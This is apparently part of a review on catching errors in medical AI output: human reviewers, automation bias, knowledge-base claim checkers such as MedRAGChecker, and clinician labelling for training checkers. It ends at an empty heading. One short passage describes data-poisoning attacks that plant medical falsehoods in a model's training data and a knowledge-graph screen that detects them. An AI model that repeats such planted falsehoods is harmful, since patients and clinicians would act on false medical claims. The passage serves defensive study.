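Some physicians evidently signed without reading closely. When transcriptionists can't make out a word, they leave a blank for the physician to fill in. In 16 of the signed notes the blank was still there, and in three of these the missing word was clinically significant. Another signed note recorded a "grown mass" where the physician had said "groin mass". Half of the notes went unsigned for more than 23 hours, and one for 146 days, by which time the physician probably remembered little of the dictation.

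### Whether the source makes the difference

The transcriptionists could check every word against a recording of what the physician had said, and replay it if they were unsure. That must have helped them catch errors that left a plausible sentence. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, the software produced "adequate evaluation to exclude neoplasia" when the physician had said "inadequate". A reader without the recording would have to know the patient to question that sentence.

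Reviewers of AI-generated images face a similar problem. *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* warns that without reference images, hallucinations may mislead even experienced readers. Lack of a reference may also explain why the physicians who signed the dictated notes, working mostly from memory, removed a smaller share of the errors than the transcriptionists did.

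But Biro's physicians also had a source to check against, the patient's message. In the ketoacidosis case it described the child's symptoms, and 15 of the 20 physicians still let the draft through. The physicians in Lahore had the full text of each case and could look things up. In both experiments, reviewers had to recognise what the symptoms meant before they could see that the advice was wrong, whereas a transcriptionist with a recording does not have to do anything comparable.

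Ashoo's account of how a physician verifies an answer helps explain the difference. She first has to check that the cited sources exist and contain what the model attributes to them, then judge whether the model interpreted them correctly, including their limits and the patients they excluded. Finally, she has to decide whether the conclusion follows from all the evidence and suits her patient. A link to the cited passage helps mostly with the first step.

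Other differences between the experiments probably matter too. Speech recognition often produced nonsense that any careful reader would notice, such as "cereal high resolution anoscopy" instead of "serial high resolution anoscopy", while a language model's errors usually read smoothly. The transcriptionists expected errors, because 96% of the raw texts had at least one and the average was about 38 per note. Editing was also their whole job, while a doctor who reads portal messages between appointments has less time and sees many error-free drafts in a row.

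O'Kane and colleagues note that omissions may be particularly hard for reviewers to spot, and Zhou's data weakly support this. Missing words made up 35% of all errors in the raw texts and 41% in the signed notes. That shift is small, and a missing word is much simpler than missing advice. To find everything a draft note has left out, a reviewer must go through the whole consultation again. In the simulations that O'Kane and colleagues reviewed, clinicians already needed 4.5 minutes on average to edit one draft note.

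Having the source probably explains part of the transcriptionists' success, but none of these experiments isolated its effect. A clinic could measure it by giving the same faulty drafts to two groups of reviewers and showing only one group the relevant guideline passage and test results. The benefit is likely to be greatest where the source alone shows whether the draft is right, as a recording does for a note or an allergy list does for a penicillin prescription. For the nitrofurantoin order, a reviewer who can see the kidney result must still think to check it against the drug.

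### Cues that tell the physician where to look

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) have since tested a way to make physicians more alert, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They randomised 72 physicians who had all been trained to use language models, for at least ten hours according to FindATrial's *Behavioral nudges to reduce doctors' overreliance on AI diagnostic suggestions*. Each physician worked through six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, a newer model than in the first trial. This time, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors for both groups.

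The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, which was meant to give the physicians realistic expectations of ChatGPT. The second was a rating of the recommendation in each case, averaged across three language models from different families and shown as a number and a coloured traffic light.

Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The lower end of that interval is close to no effect, so the benefit may be much smaller than 7.6 points. In the first trial, flawed advice had lowered physicians' scores by about 12 points. Comparing the two results doesn't show how much of that loss the cues recover, because the trials used different versions of ChatGPT and the second had no group with error-free recommendations.

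Both cues went to the same physicians, so the trial can't show which of them helped. The traffic light may account for most of the benefit, because it can help a physician decide which of the six recommendations to doubt. A benchmark score can't help her decide that because it is the same for every case, though it may make her more careful in general, or less careful if the score is high. Only a trial that tests each cue separately could confirm that the traffic light helped more.

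The traffic light is in effect a small checker whose judgement the physician sees. If it caused the result, the trial is evidence for combining a reviewer with a checker, but it is little evidence of whether people can learn to be more vigilant on their own. The trial is also weaker evidence against the objection of Zwaan and her colleagues than it may seem, because a red light gives the physician new information, which would help her whether she had trusted the machine too much or had lacked a reason to doubt a plausible statement.

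A physician may also come to rely on the light as she did on the recommendation. If three models rate the nitrofurantoin order without the patient's kidney result, all three may rate it highly, and the green light would then discourage the reviewer from opening the record. Averaging also hides disagreement between models. Ratings of 95, 95 and 20 average 70, though the 20 may come from the only model that detected the danger. The 7.6-point gain is an average over all the cases, so it does not show how well physicians did when the light was wrong.

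Warnings can also do harm by leading a physician to reject sound advice. Medical Economics reports on an essay in *JAMA* arguing that where AI alone consistently does better than doctors alone, it also does better than doctors working with AI. The essay is a perspective piece, not a test of reviewers, but it identifies a harm that the error-planting experiments mostly leave out. A full account of the review would include the sound drafts that physicians made worse, while Biro's headline results count the faulty drafts they let through.

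### An error that the reviewer saw and filed anyway

Noticing an error protects the patient only if the correction reaches the record. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a case in London where the correction did not. A healthy man in his mid-twenties received an invitation to a diabetic eye screening, although he had never had diabetes. At a blood test the next day, a nurse questioned the diagnosis, and they looked through his notes together.

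They found a summary by Annie, an AI tool from Anima Health that a general practice used to process incoming documents. The man had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but the summary recorded chest pain, shortness of breath and probable angina from coronary artery disease. It also listed type 2 diabetes and several drugs with their doses. The document supposedly came from a "Health Hospital" on "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

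Matthew Noble, a doctor who spoke for the health service, told Nolan that every document requires human review before anyone acts on it or files it. The reviewer at the practice, a staff member who condenses documents for the record, had spotted the mistake and begun to correct it, but got distracted and saved the original version. Noble called it "a one-off case of human error". Another health service worker disagreed, and told Nolan that such slips are fairly inevitable when a system produces completely inaccurate summaries.

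One case can't be used to estimate how often this happens, but it does show that the share of errors a reviewer notices is only an upper limit on the share she removes. A participant in an experiment is finished once she marks an error, while a reviewer in a medical practice still has to write the correction, save it and make sure the wrong version goes no further, often while other work interrupts her.

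A nurse and the patient caught the error after the official review had failed. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* reports a warning from Healthwatch England, the patient watchdog, that patients are often the ones who notice wrong drug names and diagnoses in consultation notes written by AI tools. One patient learned of a false diagnosis of demyelination, a form of nerve damage, after a tool dropped the word "null" from the test result "null demyelination". Patients can easily tell that they have never had diabetes, but they are less likely to recognise a wrong dose or a misreported scan.

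Software could make the slip in London less likely. The program could hide the original draft once a reviewer starts to edit it, or show her the text about to enter the record and ask her to confirm it. Neither change would help a reviewer who had not noticed the error.

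## Checking an answer's claims against a medical knowledge base

Human reviewers usually look up a statement only if they suspect an error, and they often fail to suspect one that is there. A checker model can look up every statement in an answer, including the ones that seem fine.

To check an answer's claims, a checker needs evidence from outside the model that generated the answer. Wu, Yu and Zhou (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation of Large Language Models in Medical Question Answering*, tested a method that used no outside evidence. Their Llama 2 models explained an answer, wrote questions about the explanation, answered each question with and without seeing the explanation, and counted the mismatches. A correct answer scored better than a wrong one only about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer models may question themselves better, but the references a generator provides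 are not reliable evidence either. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* reports that GPT-5 fabricated or misrepresented a third of its references on a postgraduate orthopaedic exam, including some for correct answers.

### Splitting the answer into claims

Suppose the answer about the 78-year-old woman's bladder infection now reads, "Nitrofurantoin treats bladder infections. The dose is 100 mg twice a day for five days, on an empty stomach. A probiotic prevents the nausea it can cause." The checker has five claims to test, the three from before and two new ones about the empty stomach and the probiotic.

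Each claim has to make sense by itself, because the checker will search for it separately. The "it" in the last sentence has to become "nitrofurantoin". Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, split 540 long answers on mental health and prenatal care into 27,751 claims, about 51 per answer. One claim was "Closely monitoring the condition may be recommended." It no longer named the condition, and the search returned a passage about monitoring protocols in general.

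Splitting an answer into claims can also remove words that change the meaning. For example, "Nitrofurantoin is suitable if the kidneys work normally" could become "Nitrofurantoin is suitable". *MedRAGChecker* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by having a model write each claim as a subject, a relation and an object, and keep any qualifier, such as "not", "may" or "when taken with food", in the claim.

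### Retrieving evidence for each claim

The checker next uses each claim as a query to search the knowledge base, whose documents a program has already cut into short passages. *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* (Liang, Sheffield and colleagues, 2026) used passages of 1,400 characters that overlap by 200, so that a statement at the edge of one passage is less likely to be cut in half. Careless cutting leaves useless fragments, such as the passages Huang's team found that consisted of a table heading or a single citation.

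Search programs rank passages in two main ways. Some count the words a passage shares with the claim, giving rare words more weight. Others convert the claim and each passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then favor the passages whose numbers are closest to the claim's, so "with meals" can match "with food". Many systems merge both rankings. The checker then keeps a fixed number of passages, which was ten per claim in the study by Huang and colleagues.

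A search for a false claim tends to favour text that resembles the claim. If the checker searches for "nitrofurantoin on an empty stomach", it may get passages about other drugs that patients take on an empty stomach. The checker therefore has to search for passages that could refute the claim as well as ones that could support it. Huang's team instructed their strongest search program to do this.

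In the example, suppose the search finds a guideline passage on drug choice, dose and course length, and a drug label that advises taking nitrofurantoin with food. For the probiotic, it finds one passage about nausea as a side effect and another about probiotics after other antibiotics, but nothing linking probiotics to nitrofurantoin.

### Judging each claim

A language model now reads each claim with its passages and labels the claim supported, contradicted or not covered. A claim is supported if a passage entails it, meaning that anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the claim. It is contradicted if accepting the passage means rejecting the claim, and not covered if neither follows. The model has instructions to use only the passages, ignore what it learned in training, and quote the text it relied on.

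| Claim | Passage found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrofurantoin treats bladder infections | Guideline lists it as a treatment | Supported |
| The dose is 100 mg twice a day | Guideline gives the same dose | Supported |
| The course lasts five days | Guideline gives five days | Supported |
| Patients should take it on an empty stomach | Label advises taking it with food | Contradicted |
| A probiotic prevents the nausea it causes | Nothing on probiotics with this drug | Not covered |

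The probiotic claim could still be true despite the last verdict, because the search may have missed the right passage. Checkers that can only choose between true and false tend to label such claims false, so Huang's team moved to finer verdicts. They also added a fourth verdict, "ambiguous", for claims on which the passages disagree.

Checking some claims requires calculation and judgement as well as reading. Huang and colleagues give the example of a claim that adults may take 400 mg of ibuprofen every six hours, checked against a passage that gives the dose as 5 to 10 mg per kilogram. The claimed dose is within the range for a 70 kg adult, which is 350 to 700 mg, but the checker has to assume a body weight to calculate that range. It also has to decide whether a passage written about one group of patients applies to another.

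### Combining the verdicts

Finally, the checker combines the five verdicts into one result for the answer. It could report the share of supported claims, which is 60% here. That figure is easy to compare across answers, but it treats all claims as equally important, so an answer with 19 correct claims and one tenfold overdose would score 95%.

Most safety checks would do better to flag an answer if the knowledge base contradicts any of its claims. A stricter rule also flags an answer if the knowledge base does not cover one of its claims. Both rules flag the doctor's answer because it contains a contradicted claim. If the probiotic error had been its only error, only the stricter rule would have flagged it.

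Under either rule, longer answers are more likely to trigger a false alarm. Suppose a checker wrongly contradicts 1% of true claims, and these mistakes are independent. An answer with 51 true claims then has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. A developer can reduce this chance by applying the strict rule only to claims that could cause harm, such as doses and contraindications.

### Choosing the knowledge base

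The same claim can get a different verdict from each source, because the sources cover different things.

| Source | What it covers | How current it is | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | Recommended care for common conditions, with less on rare ones | Revised every few years | Prose, often with graded recommendations |
| Drug labels | Dose, contraindications and interactions of one product | Revised when the product information changes | Text in fixed sections |
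| PubMed | Abstracts of studies on almost any medical topic | New papers every day, but old ones stay | Free text |
| Trial registries | Planned and completed trials, with results for some | Depends on updates from the trial's sponsor | Fixed fields |
| UMLS, a thesaurus from the US National Library of Medicine | Names and codes for medical concepts | Regular releases | Linked terms |
| Knowledge graphs | Relations such as "drug treats disease" | As old as the last rebuild | Linked pairs of terms |

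The drug label is the best source for checking the claim about food, while a guideline is better for checking whether nitrofurantoin is the right choice. Neither is likely to cover probiotics, but PubMed might contain a small trial on them. Adding PubMed could then change the verdict from "not covered" to "supported" on weak evidence. A sensible checker would search labels and guidelines first and mark any verdict that rests on a single study.

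Trial registries and UMLS have narrower uses. The checker can use a registry to see whether a trial cited in the answer measured the outcome that the answer reports. UMLS can be used to match terms that mean the same thing, such as "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", but it contains no treatment advice.

Even a very large collection can lack the documents a checker needs. Huang and colleagues searched 30.3 million passages from PubMed, medical textbooks and StatPearls, a clinical reference work. The collection contained 90% of the source documents for one set of test claims taken from scientific abstracts, but only 14% of those for a set of COVID-19 claims taken from the web. Its passages also had no publication dates, so the checker could not distinguish current recommendations from outdated ones.

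The checker caught fewer errors when it searched the web instead of the medical collection. With the collection, it caught 26% of the sentences that clinicians had judged wrong, compared with 15% to 17% with various Google searches. One answer equated dizziness on standing with orthostatic hypotension, which is a fall in blood pressure that may cause no symptoms. The medical collection defined the condition correctly, and the checker marked the claim as contradicted. The web search returned a page from UCLA Health, a respected hospital system, that used the two terms interchangeably, and the checker marked the claim as supported.

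### When guidelines disagree

Two trustworthy guidelines can give opposite advice. *ИИ-модели проверили на медицинских рекомендациях*, a Russian news report, describes a 2026 study in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* that encountered this problem. Researchers from Ben-Gurion University and the Israeli health organisation Clalit tested six commercial models on 225 scenarios based on 15 recommendations from Choosing Wisely, a campaign against unnecessary tests and treatments. Each scenario in which a patient needed no test was paired with one in which a similar patient did need a test.

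The models recommended unnecessary care in 5.4% of cases and wrongly withheld necessary care in 0.6%. Most of the unnecessary tests were thyroid ultrasounds and routine electrocardiograms. For thyroid nodules smaller than 1 cm, the American Thyroid Association and the American College of Radiology disagree about which patients to examine. Guy Laban, one of the researchers, said that in the same disputed situations, one model advised the unnecessary test less than 10% of the time and another did so 80% of the time. Some of that advice may have followed one society's guideline, so the 80% may not all be mistakes.

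Suppose an answer states that a 7 mm nodule needs an ultrasound, and the checker finds one passage from each society, giving opposite advice. The checker should not decide by counting passages, because if seven of ten repeat one society's advice, that may only mean that more papers in the collection quote it. It also should not rely on its own judgement, since models evidently differ a great deal on these cases.

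The checker should first test whether the two passages really conflict. They may concern different patients, or one may come from an outdated edition. If they do conflict, the checker can apply a rule the clinic set in advance, such as following the radiologists on imaging. Without such a rule, it should return a separate verdict, "guidelines disagree", with both passages, their dates and their issuing bodies. A doctor who sees only "supported" won't know that another society advises against the scan.

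A checker can do any of this only if it has both passages, and even then it can fail. Huang and colleagues found that checkers left a conflict between passages unresolved in 2.5% to 10.3% of the claims they judged, depending on the model.

### MedRAGChecker

Ji and colleagues built MedRAGChecker for language models that retrieve passages before writing an answer. It checks each claim in the answer against those passages and, in case the passages are faulty, against a knowledge graph as well.

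A small language model, trained to imitate GPT-4.1, splits the answer into claims. Its claims shared little wording with GPT-4.1's, but human annotators rated them close to the top of a five-point scale for faithfulness to the answer.

Four other small models, all specialised in biomedicine, then each estimate the probabilities that the passages support, contradict or do not cover each claim. They were trained on verdicts from GPT-4.1 rather than clinicians. MedRAGChecker takes a weighted average of their probabilities for each verdict, giving more weight to models that were better at recognising that verdict during development.

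The graph test uses the Drug Repurposing Knowledge Graph, a public network of drugs, diseases, genes and side effects from 2020. MedRAGChecker looks for the claim's subject and object in the graph by comparing names, and matches the relation to one of the graph's own, such as "treats". It then estimates how plausible the link is, even if the graph doesn't contain it. To do this it represents every drug and disease as a point in space and every relation as an arrow. If aspirin treats fever, the "treats" arrow starting from aspirin should end close to fever. The score is

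plausibility = 1 / (1 + e^d),

where d is the distance between the end of the arrow and the point for fever. A distance is never negative, so this score can't exceed one half, and Ji's team found that the raw scores were bunched in a narrow range. They stretched them to run from 0 to 1 and also took into account how closely the names matched.

MedRAGChecker combines the text score t and the graph score g on the scale of log odds:

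log odds of support = β × log(t / (1 − t)) + (1 − β) × log(g / (1 − g)).

The weight β sets how much the text score counts, and the developers tuned it on separate data. If the text and graph scores count equally, a claim with a text score of 0.93 and a graph score of 0.05 ends up at about 0.46, so a very low graph score can outweigh a high text score. If the graph doesn't contain the claim's terms, only the text score is used.

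Ji's team illustrate the benefit with the claim that doctors recommend aspirin for fever in children with viral infections. The retrieved passage described aspirin as effective against fever but later advised against giving it to these children because of Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness. The text models scored the claim at 0.93. The graph links aspirin to Reye's syndrome, and the combined score fell to 0.20. The example is somewhat idealised. It gives the graph score as −0.70, which the formula does not allow, and a link between two terms has no obvious way to represent "in children with viral infections". Simply looking up "aspirin treats fever" would probably make the claim appear plausible.

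The measured results are weaker than the example. The combined text models agreed with GPT-4.1 on 87.4% of verdicts, but mainly because they recognised claims that were not covered. For each verdict, Ji's team report an F1 score, an average of sensitivity and positive predictive value that stays low if either is low. It was 95.0% for claims that were not covered, 52.8% for supported claims and 41.3% for contradicted claims, which are the most important ones for a safety check to catch.

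GPT-4.1's labels are also an uncertain standard. Ji's team had GPT-4o label the same claims, and the two models agreed on 96.2% of those from research questions but 32.1% of those from answers to patients' questions on Reddit. A checker trained on one model's labels could therefore behave quite differently from one trained on the other's, particularly on patients' questions.

The graph changed many verdicts, and human annotators reviewed claims where it had changed the outcome. They agreed with the text models alone on 63.4% of these claims and with the combined system on 69.8%. These figures add up to more than 100%, so both versions gave the same verdict on at least 33% of the claims, and only the support score crossed a cut-off. The annotators judged the claims only by the retrieved passages, so their agreement shows that the graph helped the checker read the passages correctly, but not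 that the passages were right.

Name matching is a weak point. In a sample of 100 claims, MedRAGChecker identified the right subject 78% of the time and the right object 76% of the time. Ji's team compared spellings without a thesaurus such as UMLS, so matching through one might fix some of these errors. The share of claims with both terms in the graph also varied, from 4% to 88%, depending on the generator and the set of questions.

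Two annotators rated answers to 100 questions for correctness. Answers with a larger share of supported claims tended to get higher ratings (a correlation of 0.47). The annotators agreed only modestly with each other (a kappa of 0.32), which limits how high that correlation could be. Ji and colleagues recommend the system for screening and debugging, with human oversight where the stakes are high.

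### Screening with a graph alone

Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, use only a knowledge graph to screen for medical falsehoods that a model repeats because someone planted them in its training data. The screen compares relations stated in the model's output, such as a drug treating a disease, with those in the graph. The graph stays the same even if the model words its answer differently each time, and a reviewer can see which relation failed to match.

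The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports a sensitivity of 91.9% and an F1 of 85.7% for the screen. These figures imply a positive predictive value of about 80%, so roughly one flag in five was a false alarm.

The share of flags that are false alarms would rise in a clinic where errors are rarer. If half of the texts in the test were harmful, the screen's specificity was about 77%. At that specificity, nearly nine in ten flags would be false alarms if the generator erred in 2.9% of answers, the lowest rate in NOHARM.

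A graph is also better suited to claims that relate two terms, such as "Nitrofurantoin treats bladder infections." Simple graphs of drugs and diseases usually leave out conditions and numbers, such as those in "Take it with food for five days." The 91.9% is therefore weak evidence of how the screen would handle ordinary mistakes in dosing or timing.

### How many errors the checks find in long answers

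Huang and colleagues tested the whole procedure on errors that clinicians had found. Clinicians had marked 225 sentences in the 540 answers as false. Five clinicians then reviewed these and kept 86 as errors. The best combination of search program and checker, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for the verdicts, contradicted a claim in 22 of the 86 sentences, a sensitivity of 26%.

The same combination caught 79% of the false claims in SciFact-Open, a collection of short scientific claims taken from research abstracts. The knowledge base contained most of the articles needed to judge those claims. A developer who tested only on such a collection would overestimate the checker's sensitivity on long answers by a factor of about three.

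Sensitivity rose to 42% when claims that the knowledge base did not cover also counted as errors, and to 56%, or 48 of the 86 sentences, when ambiguous claims counted too. In ten of those 48, however, the checker's reason differed from the clinicians', so a reviewer who followed its explanation would have looked for the wrong mistake. The checker marked every claim in the other 38 sentences as supported.

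The strictest rule leaves people with many sentences to check. Clinicians had originally marked about 2% of the full set of 10,174 sentences as false. The reported scores imply that the rule flagged around 3,300 sentences, including about 100 of the marked ones. Some of the other flagged sentences may also be false, since nobody rechecked the ones clinicians had left unmarked. Even so, few clinics could have a person read a third of all sentences.

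The 26% sensitivity is based on 86 sentences, so the true figure could be between about 18% and 36%. The five clinicians also saw six checkers' verdicts before deciding. If this swayed them towards the checkers, the real sensitivity is lower. Some of the errors are minor, such as the loose use of "orthostatic hypotension", and the result doesn't show whether the checker does better on dangerous ones.

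To find out what went wrong, Huang's team had Claude Opus 4.7, a language model, examine 200 retrieved passages from each of four search programs and 281 written explanations from each of six checkers. The table gives the lowest and highest rates. One passage or explanation can have several faults.

| Stage | Fault | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Passage is about something else | 14–35% of passages |
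| Retrieval | Passage is too broad or too narrow, for example about other patients | 56–72% |
| Retrieval | Source is weak, such as a small case series or an opinion | 28–62% |
| Retrieval | Passage mentions the topic but neither affirms nor denies the claim | 41–55% |
| Retrieval | Passage is badly cut | 0–9% |
| Verdict | Checker ignores relevant passages | 3–21% of explanations |
| Verdict | Checker relies on an off-topic or weak passage | 0.4–6% |
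| Verdict | Checker misreads a passage | 1–16% |
| Verdict | Checker concludes more than the passages show | 6–22% |
| Verdict | Checker leaves conflicting passages unresolved | 3–10% |
| Verdict | Checker misses reasoning that a clinician would supply | 2–3% |
| Verdict | Checker is too confident | 3–15% |
| Verdict | Checker is too hesitant | 1–6% |
| Verdict | Verdict contradicts the checker's own explanation | 0–2% |
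| Verdict | Checker uses information that is not in the passages | 0–3% |

The retrieval figures are more reliable than the verdict figures. Claude's labels agreed closely with human annotators' on passages (a kappa of 0.86) but only moderately on explanations (0.57). Agreement was poor (0.26) on whether a checker had ignored relevant passages.

Huang and colleagues did not assign each missed error to retrieval or to the verdict, but retrieval looks like the bigger problem for the best combination. Only 14.5% of the passages from the best search program were free of all five faults, while 89% of GPT-5.4's explanations were sound at every step. These percentages are not directly comparable, because each claim had ten passages and one good passage may be enough. But a checker can reason soundly from passages that don't address an error and still miss it. This probably happened often, since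 GPT-5.4 reasoned well on most claims and the combination still missed three quarters of the errors.

When parts of the system were replaced, however, sensitivity varied more with the checker than with the search program. With GPT-5.4 as the checker, the four search programs gave sensitivities of 19% to 26%, differences that could be due to chance. With the best search program, the six checkers ranged from 8% to 35%. The smallest checker, Mistral Small 3, had the highest sensitivity but also the lowest share of sound explanations, 64%. Huang's team attribute much of its success to lucky guesses.

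Raising GPT-5.4's reasoning setting from lowest to highest did not help either. The model produced about eight times as much reasoning text, but its sensitivity stayed at 26%. Newer models may do better, but they still can't find a contradiction if the passages don't contain one.

### Missing advice and wrong conclusions

Even with its two faulty claims corrected, the nitrofurantoin answer would be unsafe for this patient because it leaves out the warning about poor kidney function. The checker would miss this omission because it looks up only the claims an answer contains.

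In the study of long answers, the five clinicians reviewed the 225 marked sentences and decided that 37 had an omission but no false statement. MedRAGChecker can list missing claims if it has a reference answer to compare with, but a clinic has no reference answer for a new question.

A wrong conclusion can also pass the check. Suppose the answer had been that nitrofurantoin treats bladder infections, that this patient has one, and that she should therefore take it. The first two statements are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. The checker can miss this error because it splits the argument into separate claims and doesn't test whether one follows from another.

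The checker could test the conclusion as a separate claim, but no guideline mentions this patient. To contradict the conclusion, the checker would have to combine her kidney result with the label's warning. Huang and colleagues describe a similar case, in which the claim that elderly patients need a lower dose follows only from two passages together. One links age to declining liver function, and the other links declining liver function to the dose. Searching for each claim separately may never retrieve both passages together.

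Human readers can also miss a wrong conclusion when every citation behind it is accurate. Ashoo notes that there is little direct evidence on how often physicians catch such errors. He cites the study by Liang and colleagues here, but it mainly documents correct conclusions that lack support.

Liang's team had GPT-5, o3-mini and GPT-3.5 assess 97 clinical trials for risk of bias, meaning the chance that flaws in a trial's design or conduct distorted its result. The models agreed with human reviewers in 90% to 98% of cases on a two-category scale, depending on the type of bias, but in only 42% to 71% on the exact rating. GPT-5 then checked each judgement and its explanation against five passages from the trial report, and found support for only 60% to 65% of them.

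Some judgements may have been unsupported because of the check's limits. The relevant text could have been outside the five passages. "No information" was also a permitted response, and a passage can hardly confirm that something is absent from the rest of the report. Still, a reviewer who treated every unsupported judgement as wrong would have rejected many correct ones.

An answer can therefore reach a wrong conclusion even when its claims are supported, so a checker that measures support should not present its result as a measure of correctness. For prescriptions, a developer can catch some of these errors by adding a search that doesn't depend on the answer's claims. Whenever an answer names a drug, the checker could fetch the label's sections on contraindications and interactions and compare them with the patient's record. This would catch the nitrofurantoin error if the record contains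 a recent kidney result, but not a missing instruction to go to hospital, because no drug name would trigger the search.

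## Training and testing a checker with clinicians' labels

Developers measure how often a checker is right by comparing its verdicts with human labels. They can also use labels to train the checker. A program then adjusts a language model's parameters (the numbers inside it) until the model's verdicts match the labels. Instead of training a checker, developers can prompt a general model, which means giving it only written instructions.

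Clinicians' time is expensive, so some developers train the checker on labels from another language model and keep the clinicians' labels for the test. Readers can easily confuse testing with training, because a checker "validated against 12 physicians" may not have been trained on any of those physicians' labels.

### Writing the labelling rules

Annotators need written rules on what counts as each verdict, because datasets can label partly supported claims differently. *Med-V1* (Jin, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a claim that four treatments reduce the symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder, paired with an article that covered only two of them. The dataset's label for the pair was "neutral", but Med-V1, a small checker, answered "partial agreement". The label would be "partially supported" under the rules of MedFact, a Chinese dataset, and "not supported" under those of VeriFact,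 a checker for hospital records. A checker trained under one set of rules and tested under another will appear to make errors even if it reads every article correctly.

The rules must also state what annotators may rely on. *MEDFACT* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a claim about the normal range of the enzyme AST. The retrieved text explained the blood test but didn't give the range, so the correct label was "uncertain", even for an annotator who knew the range.

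If the labels include severity, the rules should define it by the effect on diagnosis or treatment, as Asgari and colleagues did. This definition is easier to apply consistently than a scale from "minor" to "serious".

### Choosing annotators and collecting labels

Annotators should know the subject of the answers they label. In *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*, Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025) gave radiology texts to radiologists and Spanish translations to bilingual doctors, then used the labels to test MedVAL, their method for training checkers.

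Annotators should also not know who or what wrote the text. In *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues (2025) removed the models' names and shuffled the answers before physicians rated them. They wrote 500 new test cases, because a model may already have seen published ones in training. Blinding was particularly important because three of the four authors work for John Snow Labs, whose own model the physicians preferred to GPT-4o.

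Careful labelling is slow. For *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) had 25 clinicians label 13,290 statements about hospital patients, three to each statement. This took 1,618 hours, or about two and a half minutes per label. At that pace, three clinicians would need more than six hours in total to label one answer with 51 claims, the average in the study by Huang and colleagues.

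### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Two annotators who label at random will still agree on some answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of answers on which they agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

Suppose two clinicians each judge the same 100 answers.

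| | Second clinician: wrong | Second clinician: sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First clinician: wrong | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| First clinician: sound | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

They agree on 6 + 84 = 90 answers, so p_o is 0.90. The first clinician calls 10% of the answers wrong and the second 12%. By chance, both would call an answer wrong in 0.10 × 0.12 = 1.2% of cases, and both would call it sound in 0.90 × 0.88 = 79.2%. That makes p_e 0.804, and

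κ = (0.90 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804) = 0.49.

Kappa is much lower than the raw agreement because most answers are sound and both clinicians usually say so. Of the 16 answers that at least one clinician called wrong, both called only six wrong. If each had called half of the answers wrong and they had still agreed on 90, kappa would have been 0.80. Kappas from datasets with different error rates are therefore hard to compare.

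Some researchers prefer Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and depends less on how common errors are. For the table above, AC1 is 0.88. A reader who sees only that figure could easily miss how poorly the two clinicians agreed about the errors. Krippendorff's alpha, a third measure, can also be used with more than two annotators.

### Settling disagreements

Chung's team took the majority label for each statement. All three clinicians chose different labels for 478 statements, so two more physicians labelled those. If those two also disagreed, they discussed the statement with a third until they reached a consensus. Aali's team had 750 of their 840 texts graded by only one physician each, so those texts had no second grade that could reveal a mistake.

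A majority vote makes a 2–1 decision look the same as a unanimous one. A developer should keep the individual votes, because a checker's mistake on a unanimous label is more worrying than a mistake on a disputed one. Dropping the disputed items would make the labels cleaner, but it would also remove many of the hardest cases from the test.

### How disagreement limits a checker

If clinicians label similar answers in opposite ways, the checker gets contradictory examples. Random mistakes partly cancel out over many examples, but the checker learns any mistake that clinicians make consistently.

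Disagreement also limits how accurately anyone can measure the checker. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong. A clinician misses ten of them and mistakenly calls 50 sound answers wrong, so her labels mark 90 answers as wrong. A perfect checker would flag only the 50 wrong answers. Measured against her labels, it would catch 40 of 90, a sensitivity of 44%, while a checker that copied all her mistakes would score 100%.

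Jin's team had three annotators with biomedical training grade 100 pairs of claims and articles on a five-point scale, from strong contradiction to strong agreement, then discuss their differences and agree on a final grade for each pair. The annotators' original grades matched the final grades on only 54, 57 and 69 of the 100 pairs. Even when the scale was reduced to three verdicts, they matched on only 73, 75 and 78. A perfect checker would have appeared to make many errors if it had been tested against any one annotator's original grades.

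Aali's team compared six kinds of text and found that their best model tended to score higher on those where physicians agreed more (a correlation of 0.67). Physicians agreed least on one-line summaries of patients' questions (an alpha of 0.56), and no model did well on them. The correlation is weak evidence because it comes from only six kinds of text, and some texts may be hard for both physicians and models.

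Clinicians disagree most about errors, which a checker is meant to find. In Chung's study, pairs of clinicians agreed on 88.5% of the claims taken from summaries written by a language model. They agreed on only 34.0% of the claims that at least one of the three clinicians had labelled "not supported". This figure is low partly because one dissenting vote is enough to put a claim in this group. Still, the reported figures imply that all three clinicians chose "not supported" for only about one in fifteen of these claims.

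### Where the training labels came from

| System | Labels that trained it | Human labels that tested it |
|---|---|---|
| MedVAL | GPT-4o's grades of texts it had written or damaged on purpose | 12 physicians' grades of 840 texts |
| Models trained on MedFact | A model's drafts, corrected by two students | Labels made the same way for other questions |
| VeriFact | None, because it is only prompted | Clinicians' labels for 13,290 statements |
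| Med-V1 | Votes of three language models on 1.5 million pairs | Five existing datasets |

Of the four, only the models trained on MedFact learned from labels that people had checked one by one, and those people were students.

### MedVAL

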